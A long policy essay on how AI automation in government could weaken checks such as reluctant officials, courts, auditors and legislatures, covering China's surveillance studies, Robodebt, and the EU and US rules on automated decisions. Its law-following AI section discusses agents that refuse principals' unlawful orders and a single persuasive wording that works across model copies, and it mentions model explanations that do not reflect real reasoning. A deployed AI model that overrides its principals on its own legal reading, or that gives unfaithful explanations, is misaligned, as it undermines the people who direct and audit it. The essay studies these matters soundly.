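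Selective enforcement may also keep bad laws alive by sparing the people with the power to change them. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, an essay written as a fictional speech from 2031, describes a machine that detects almost every crime. The speaker says that most drug laws would not have lasted a week if the police had enforced them against the children of prosecutors, legislators and CEOs. The machine does not force repeal, although many people in the story expect it to. The offenders it exposes lose the standing to campaign against the law, and the wealthy ones ask officials for individual mercy. Long public lists of criminals also alarm voters. Crime then falls so far that the state can punish most of the remaining offenders, and the old penalties stay.

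The story is a thought experiment, so it shows only that repeal need not follow. By contrast, the American states that banned red-light cameras kept the rule against running red lights but restored the gap in its enforcement.

Oei and Ring expect enforcement gaps to shrink faster for unsophisticated and already targeted groups than for others. Record matching can fully check a cleaner's wages, for instance, but the owner of several partnerships remains difficult to audit, so AI could remove the cleaner's room for mistakes while leaving the owner's intact. To limit such effects, Oei and Ring suggest keeping some government databases separate, restricting what agencies collect, and redesigning laws for a world where violations are likely to be detected.

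### Officials who refuse, delay or leak

In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in his safe and did nothing. He later handed it to a congressional committee. Leaks have also limited state power. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Two years later an appeals court found that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress ended it.

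Coercing a whole population has required an enormous staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 inhabitants, and nearly 190,000 informants. Yet when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on October 9 of that year, the local commanders did not use the force they had assembled, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

A simple formula shows why numbers matter. If an unlawful order needs n people, and each has an independent chance q of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is

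1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose q, each person's independent chance of exposing a plan, is 1 percent. With ten people, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent. With 100 it is 63 percent, and with 1,000 exposure is nearly certain. If software lets ten officials do the work of 1,000, a plan that would almost surely have leaked will probably stay secret.

The formula overstates how much reluctant officials limit the state, however, because officials do not decide independently. They watch what their colleagues do, and leaders pick loyal people for sensitive work. The historian Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), studied a German police battalion of about 500 men sent to murder the Jews of Józefów in Poland in 1942. Their commander offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted at first. Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of those ordered to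 shoot kept doing so. In a far less extreme case, Robodebt went ahead despite warnings from government lawyers.

Officials can also refuse orders for bad reasons. In the American South, many resisted court orders to desegregate schools. A state whose staff carried out every order would have integrated those schools sooner, but it would also have carried out the audits Nixon wanted of his political enemies.

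### A state that needs fewer people

Some AI researchers extend this argument from single orders to the whole relationship between a state and its citizens. They argue that governments have served the public partly because they depended on it. Governments needed taxes, so they had a reason to support productive work and innovation. They also needed capable workers and motivated soldiers, which encouraged public schooling and wider political rights. Dictators needed guards and clerks, who might turn against them. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, ran the offices, guarded the streets and interpreted the law, all these reasons to care about ordinary people would weaken at the same time.

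This outcome could come about without anyone planning it. A government might automate its offices to save money, reduce corruption or keep up with a rival state, and each step could look sensible. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Distributing the wealth from AI through the state would protect people's incomes, but it could also make citizens more dependent on the government than the government was on them.

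The usual historical comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments need little from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway, which has a great deal of oil, was a democracy before it found the oil and remains a secure one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists dispute this finding for the decades after governments nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s.

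American retirees are another counterexample. Few work for the state or serve in its army, and most receive far more in benefits than they currently pay in taxes, yet politicians fear them because they vote. A group can keep its influence through elections alone, at least while enough other people are willing to defend the elections. Automation also makes governments newly dependent on chip makers, engineers and the companies that supply the models. These groups could obstruct a government too, though they are few and have their own interests. No state has come near the degree of automation the argument assumes, and the IRS had to start hiring again within months of its cuts.

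### Surveillance and protest in China

Two studies of China test parts of this argument in a state where elections and courts were already weak. Xu Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot tell which citizens are hostile has to keep everybody reasonably content, for example with public services. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on pleasing the rest.

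Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that got a system with changes in other counties over the same period (difference-in-differences). After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. This supports the claim that a state with better information has less need to satisfy its citizens, but it does not show that such a state needs less money for policing, since security spending rose.

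The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways. If officials installed the systems early where they expected trouble, some of the extra arrests might have happened anyway. Political arrests are also hard to count in a country that does not report them openly.

*AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) combines records of government purchases of facial recognition with data on protests across China since the early 2010s. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area, so comparing places with and without cameras would be misleading. The paper therefore compares how protests responded to weather that usually makes them more likely, and finds a weaker response where the police had bought more facial recognition. Companies that won these contracts went on to develop more new software, including for commercial customers,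 and were more likely to export their products.

Using weather makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison. But protest data can miss events that the authorities keep out of the news, and other changes in policing may have accompanied facial recognition. Fewer protests also do not mean that people were more satisfied. Both studies concern tools that identify and track people, rather than language models that could read what millions of them write.

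### Software that refuses unlawful orders

If software replaces officials who might have refused orders, designers could try to build refusal into it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey the law even when the person instructing them wants otherwise. Kolt places the question of whether and why agents should obey the law within an emerging field called legal alignment. Writing in Lawfare, the proposal's supporters argued that AI agents should be used for high-stakes government work only if they refuse to violate a core set of prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law. They contrasted such agents with "AI henchmen".

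*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) bases the proposal on the law governing human agents. Employees must obey the law even when acting for an employer, so an employer cannot escape responsibility by giving an illegal job to a subordinate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* adds that refusal prevents an unlawful act, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward. It also says the standard should be law rather than morality because laws come from recognized written sources, they are usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

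The proposal works best when the law is clear. For example, an agent that received Nixon's list today would have an easy decision, because since 1998 a federal statute has barred presidents and their staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

Robodebt would have been a harder case, because its legality was disputed for years. An agent that accepted the department's view of the law would have sent the notices, while one that relied on its own reading would have let a program, probably built by a private company, overrule an elected government. As a compromise, the agent could refuse clear violations and send doubtful cases to a person outside the department, but officials would still argue about which cases were clear.

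Lawful orders can also be terrible. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to seize people who had escaped from slavery. Some officials refused, but an AI agent that followed only the law would have helped to catch them. Law-following AI could therefore replace only part of the protection that reluctant people have provided, and a legislature could remove even that part by changing the law.

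Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so in the formula for leaks, a thousand copies with the same training may count as little more than one official. If the model reliably refuses an order, every copy refuses, which is a more complete refusal than any human workforce has managed. But a wording that persuades one copy to comply will probably work on the others. A government could also retrain the model or switch to one that complies.

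An AI agent's refusal would protect people better if someone outside the agency learned of it. The 1998 statute requires IRS employees who receive a forbidden audit request to report it to the agency's inspector general. Unless an AI agent had a similar duty and a secure way to report, an official whose order it refused could give the job to another program.

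## Whether courts, legislatures and auditors can keep up

An AI agent's refusal or mistake can be corrected only if someone outside the agency finds out and has the power to act. That person is usually a judge, a legislator or an auditor. Legislatures decide how many of each to fund, but have not tied those numbers to how many decisions agencies make.

### What a challenger has to show

Anyone who wants a US court to strike down a federal rule must first show that the rule harms them. They can then argue that Congress never gave the agency the power to issue it, that the agency skipped a required step, or that the agency reasoned badly. The test for bad reasoning comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency fails the test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem,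 contradicted its own evidence, or gave a reason too implausible to count as a difference of opinion.

Courts still require agencies to stay within their authority and explain their decisions. Law360's *Trump Public Loan Forgiveness Rule Is Unlawful, Judges Find* reports that in June 2026 judges struck down an Education Department rule that narrowed student loan forgiveness for public service workers. They found that the department had no authority to limit forgiveness that way. Law360's *HUD Grant Conditions Void For Failing APA, Judge Rules* reports that in August a Rhode Island judge threw out new conditions on housing grants because the government had not sufficiently explained why it needed them. Neither ground depends on who or what drafted the text. If a model invents a citation or overlooks a key comment, a challenger can win by pointing out the error without mentioning AI.

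Challenging the use of AI itself is harder. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, draw on older cases that require an agency basing a rule on a computer model to explain the model's assumptions and defend any part that a challenger disputes. They argue that an agency relying on a language model must likewise explain why it chose that model, how it prompted it and how it checked the output. They also cite an appeals court's warning that officials who depend on "severely skewed" staff summaries may fail in their duty to consider comments. DOGE's plan for cutting federal rules allowed 12 minutes of human review for an AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each comment. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and concede that agencies may never hand over as much work to AI as DOGE proposed.

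Challengers also face the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Judges usually decide from the record the agency compiled, which leaves out internal drafts. The Supreme Court did look behind an official explanation in 2019, when it blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason was "contrived". The challengers in that case had obtained emails and testimony from outside the official record. Someone who suspects that a model wrote a rule would need comparable evidence to persuade a judge to look beyond the agency's record.

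### Finding out which rules AI wrote

Bridget Dooling's forthcoming article on outside helpers starts from the lack of evidence about which rules were written with AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and AI-written text can pass undetected. A person with a good legal argument against AI drafting therefore does not know which rule to challenge.

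The public has never known which employees drafted a given rule. Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable as long as people could assume that the agency controlled the writing. The use of contractors had already weakened that assumption. Dooling and Potter warn in *Regulatory Body Shops* that hiring firms to work on rules can erode an agency's own expertise and put the rules at legal risk, though some agencies do it because they lack staff. Hiring a contractor at least produces a contract and invoices, whereas a lawyer's use of a chatbot may leave no record. Dooling also thinks that having an official sign off is not enough, and calls the "human in the loop" an "impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public".

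Members of the public can ask an agency whether and how it used AI by submitting a comment on a proposed rule, since the agency has to answer significant comments. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes how the policy group Governing for Impact did this with a proposed rule on civil service jobs. The group asked which AI product the agency had used, if any, what prompts staff had typed and how they had checked the results. Ascher admits that the law may not require disclosure of every use.

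Some groups have requested records and then sued for them. Student Defense (2026) sued the Education Department after it left five requests, two of them about AI in rulemaking, unanswered for about three months. The legal deadline is 20 business days. Democracy Forward sued four agencies, including HUD and OMB, for records on the use of AI to remove regulations. HUD withheld more than 100 documents in response to one request. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD claimed that AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" fall under a privilege meant for officials' internal discussions. If courts accept that claim, agencies will be able to keep such prompts secret.

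Sometimes the agency also lacks information about the model it buys. A post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog argues that the federal rules for buying commercial products are a major barrier to learning how a vendor trained its model.

No court appears to have struck down a federal rule because AI helped to write it. The closest decision came on May 7, 2026, when Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government had unlawfully canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth roughly $100 million according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). DOGE officials had given ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government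 and ChatGPT", as SDNY Blog reports.

If other judges agree, agencies cannot escape responsibility by blaming their software. But McMahon relied on the First Amendment and DOGE's lack of authority, so the decision does not settle how much reasoning officials must do themselves when they write a rule. The plaintiffs also had evidence of the prompts, which Dooling's challenger lacks.

Former federal officials have warned, in the Bloomberg report that SEJ excerpts and at a 2025 event that Government Executive covered, that courts may overturn AI-assisted rules. Another Notice & Comment post makes a narrower prediction that seems more likely to come true. Its author thinks AI use alone is unlikely to decide a case, but could lead a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons to rule against it.

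### Fifty judges and ten million decisions

Courts also need time to hear the challenges. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year about benefits or fines, and people appeal 1 percent of them. Fifty judges who each work 1,600 hours a year can give every appeal eight hours. If AI lets the agency make ten million decisions a year, while the appeal rate and the number of judges stay the same, the judges can give each appeal only 48 minutes.

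| | Appeals a year | Judge's time per appeal | Added to the backlog each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 8 hours | 0 |
| Ten times the decisions, same scrutiny | 100,000 | 8 hours | 90,000 |
| Ten times the decisions, no backlog | 100,000 | 48 minutes | 0 |
| AI does three quarters of the judges' work | 100,000 | 2 hours | 60,000 |
| One ruling settles nine in ten appeals | 100,000 | 8 hours for the rest | About 50 |

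If appeals rise tenfold and judges still spend eight hours on each, someone who appeals at the end of the first year joins a queue that would take nine years to clear. To avoid a backlog without spending less time on each appeal, the court would need ten times as many judges, or AI that could do nine tenths of their current work. Real increases in the number of judges are much smaller. In December 2024 President Biden vetoed a bill that would have created 66 federal district judgeships over about a decade, an increase of roughly a tenth. RealClearPolicy's *AI Tools for an Overburdened Regulatory System* (2026) adds that judges may have more work per case, because they can no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

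Judges can already use AI to find precedents and summarize files, but checking the results takes time. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff had used AI tools. The judiciary has had trouble agreeing on its own rules for AI. Officials are close to shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

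The appeal rate could rise or fall. If the agency made ten million decisions a year and AI-written claims raised the rate from 1 to 2 percent, courts would receive another 100,000 appeals. Tribunal decisions covered about 0.07 percent of Robodebt's unlawful debts, and at that rate the same ten million decisions would produce only 7,000 appeals. Judges would have spare capacity, but almost none of the agency's mistakes would reach them, so a short queue is poor evidence that a court is keeping up.

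A single ruling on a question shared by many appeals helps far more than faster judges do. The last row of the table assumes that nine in ten appeals raise the same question and that a judge spends 400 hours answering it, which delays about 50 other cases. Automation makes shared questions more common because one software error affects everyone the software covers. The ruling can also help people who never appealed.

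A court ruling against an agency helps people who didn't sue only if it applies to them. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether federal judges may cancel an agency rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the answer is no, people would have to bring their own cases or join a class action. An agency can then keep using the same method on everyone else, as the Australian government did when it corrected the debts of people who won their challenges but kept averaging other people's income.

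The ruling also has to come soon. If the test case takes two years, the agency will have made 20 million decisions by then, and 18 million of them may share the flaw. Caputo warns that canceling all of an automated system's decisions could overwhelm the agency and leave people unsure where they stand. He would often let the decisions stand while the agency fixes the problem, though he accepts that they might have to be canceled if the system wrongly denied benefits to many people.

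### The case that AI makes government easier to inspect

Caputo is nevertheless hopeful about AI and oversight. In his account, governments have faced a dilemma since the 1880s, when Congress set up a commission to regulate the railroads. An agency that knows enough to handle railroads or air pollution becomes too complicated for judges and legislators to follow. So they have checked its procedure instead, asking whether it kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. Agencies responded with longer records, which made the agencies even harder to understand.

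AI might let outsiders examine the substance of agency decisions at a reasonable cost. A judge's clerk could ask an AI which assumption drives a cost estimate and be directed to the right page of the record. An agency can also log a model's inputs, outputs and version. Correcting a model changes every later case it handles, whereas a court that corrects one claims examiner doesn't change how thousands of others work.

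Caputo wants agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system they rely on for rules or individual decisions. It would cover the system's purpose, training data, test results for different groups, known failures, responsible officials and every change. If an update significantly altered the results, for instance by lowering the share of disability claims approved, the agency would have to give public notice, because it would in effect have changed its rule. Courts would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met independent auditing standards, but a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

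The proposal depends on oversight costs growing more slowly than the activity being overseen. Caputo says that if audits become more expensive in step with the complexity of the systems, his plan fails and the dossier is just more paperwork. For large numbers of similar decisions, statistics give some reason for optimism. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about

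n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

An auditor would need to sample about 1,825 cases to estimate an error rate near 5 percent to within one percentage point, whether the agency made one million decisions or ten million. At an hour per case, one person could review the sample in a little more than a year.

Auditing a sample of about 2,000 decisions would measure the error rate without correcting the errors. If 5 percent of ten million decisions were wrong, the people affected would still have to get 500,000 mistakes fixed. The sample would also reveal little about small groups, because it would include only about two people from a group that makes up one in a thousand recipients. Auditors also need evidence that the agency did not collect. Robodebt's files often contained a yearly income but no payslips, so checking the arithmetic would have found little wrong.

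Caputo suggests that AI could audit every case instead of a sample, since checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it. That would find more individual mistakes, but an auditing model from the same developer might miss the kinds of errors the first model tends to make. He acknowledges that a model can give a convincing explanation that does not reflect what led to its decision, so he would check the explanation against the case file and test the system on similar cases.

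Some of his ideas need no new technology. For example, an agency could record how often each human reviewer rejects the software's recommendation and how long each review takes. If a reviewer approves files faster than anyone could read them, the reviewer isn't examining them. Michigan's unemployment agency could have used such figures to check whether its staff were examining fraud findings.

All of this requires agencies to keep the records and hand them over. But HUD has claimed privilege for its prompts, and the National Archives has an exemption for AI use of "personal convenience." The technology to make the state's work open to inspection largely exists, but so far officials have often been able to choose whether to allow it.

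### Congress and its auditors

Congress can demand records that a private challenger cannot get, but it has few people to read them. House committee staff fell from about 2,000 around 1980 to about 1,200 in 2015. GAO shrank from more than 5,000 employees to about 3,500 in 2024. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget nearly in half, but Congress kept it at about $812 million. Federal spending and regulation grew over the same decades, so each auditor has had more to cover.

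Legislators have started to use AI too. The House banned Microsoft's Copilot from staff computers in March 2024, then announced in September 2025 that it would offer up to 6,000 licenses for it. Caputo imagines a more specialized tool, built by GAO or the Congressional Research Service, that staff could use to ask about any major rule. It might alert a legislator that an agency had given a phrase in an old statute a new meaning, years before the issue reached court. He notes that the tool would not make legislators want to supervise an agency if they would rather blame it.

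GAO also cannot force an agency to follow its conclusions. It said the administration broke the law by cancelling housing money that Congress had approved, but the National Urban League and local housing groups still had to sue in September 2026 (Roll Call, *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback*, 2026). More auditors, human or AI, could produce more such findings, but a court would still have to enforce them.

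Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit and can see records that outsiders cannot, such as the models the IRS uses to choose audits. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them, including those at the Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs departments. That September a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful because the president had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons. She did not reinstate the inspectors, since Trump could have dismissed them again after giving notice.

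Their offices are still working, and the inspectors for the IRS and Social Security published critical reports in 2025 and 2026, including the audit that explained how Social Security counts waiting times. But some may be changing their priorities. An acting inspector general, quoted in a July 2026 Government Executive headline, called it "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the focus on fraud. Looking for fraud in federal programs is part of the job, but it does not replace checking whether an agency's own software treats people lawfully.

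Caputo would rely on audit units within agencies, on inspectors general and GAO, and on a central review office, possibly within OMB. Of these, only GAO is outside the executive branch. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protection that kept presidents from freely firing the heads of independent agencies. If courts deferred to audits by people the president can fire, they could end up deferring to the president.

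### Legal limits on automated decisions

Lawmakers can also limit automation in advance, so that judges don't have to sort through millions of decisions later. Europe has gone furthest. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes this entitlement as perhaps the first regulation of AI. In 2025 the EU's top court held that people must get an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

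The right has large exceptions. Companies can automate decisions that a contract requires or that a person has explicitly agreed to. More importantly for government, a country can authorize automated decisions by law if it provides safeguards. Germany has let tax offices issue fully automated assessments since 2017, and its general administrative law allows automated decisions where a statute permits them and officials have no discretion. A separate EU directive covers the police.

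The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. It classes others as high-risk, including systems that decide who gets public benefits and many used in policing, migration and the courts. Developers must test these high-risk systems, document them and build in logging. Public bodies that use them must assess the effect on people's rights, keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent staff to oversee them. People can ask for an explanation of a decision.

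The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses, along with many systems that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Its preamble says that systems tax and customs authorities use for administrative work should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. The high-risk duties were supposed to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have been working to postpone them to December 2027.

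US rules for the government's own AI are mainly executive guidance. An April 2025 OMB memo covers "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems beforehand, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who run them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Caputo notes that the memo also told agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". It does not cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. A later administration can replace the memo without asking Congress. Caputo wants to put similar duties into statute so that courts can enforce them.

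| | Main requirement | Main exemptions | Limit on volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A person takes part in serious decisions | Consent, contracts, laws that allow automation | Only if human review takes time |
| AI Act | Testing, logs, oversight and explanations | Military, national security, minor tasks | Only for banned uses |
| OMB memo | Testing, monitoring, oversight and appeals | National security systems, waivers | None |

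All these rules mainly concern decisions about individuals. Using a chatbot to draft a regulation would probably fall outside the high-risk and high-impact categories, and the GDPR's right does not cover the drafting of general rules.

Human review limits the number of decisions only if each review takes substantial time. An official who spends ten minutes on each case can handle 9,600 a year, so ten million decisions would need more than 1,000 reviewers. At one minute each, about 100 would be enough. EU data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so a signature alone is not enough. But neither these rules nor China's 2021 penalty law sets a minimum review time.

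Jury trials are a much firmer limit on enforcement. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through its own judges, because defendants have a right to a jury. AI can prepare a complaint in minutes, but a trial still needs a judge, a courtroom and jurors for several days. The decision covers only some kinds of penalty, and most defendants settle before trial, so an agency could still use AI to send many more settlement offers.
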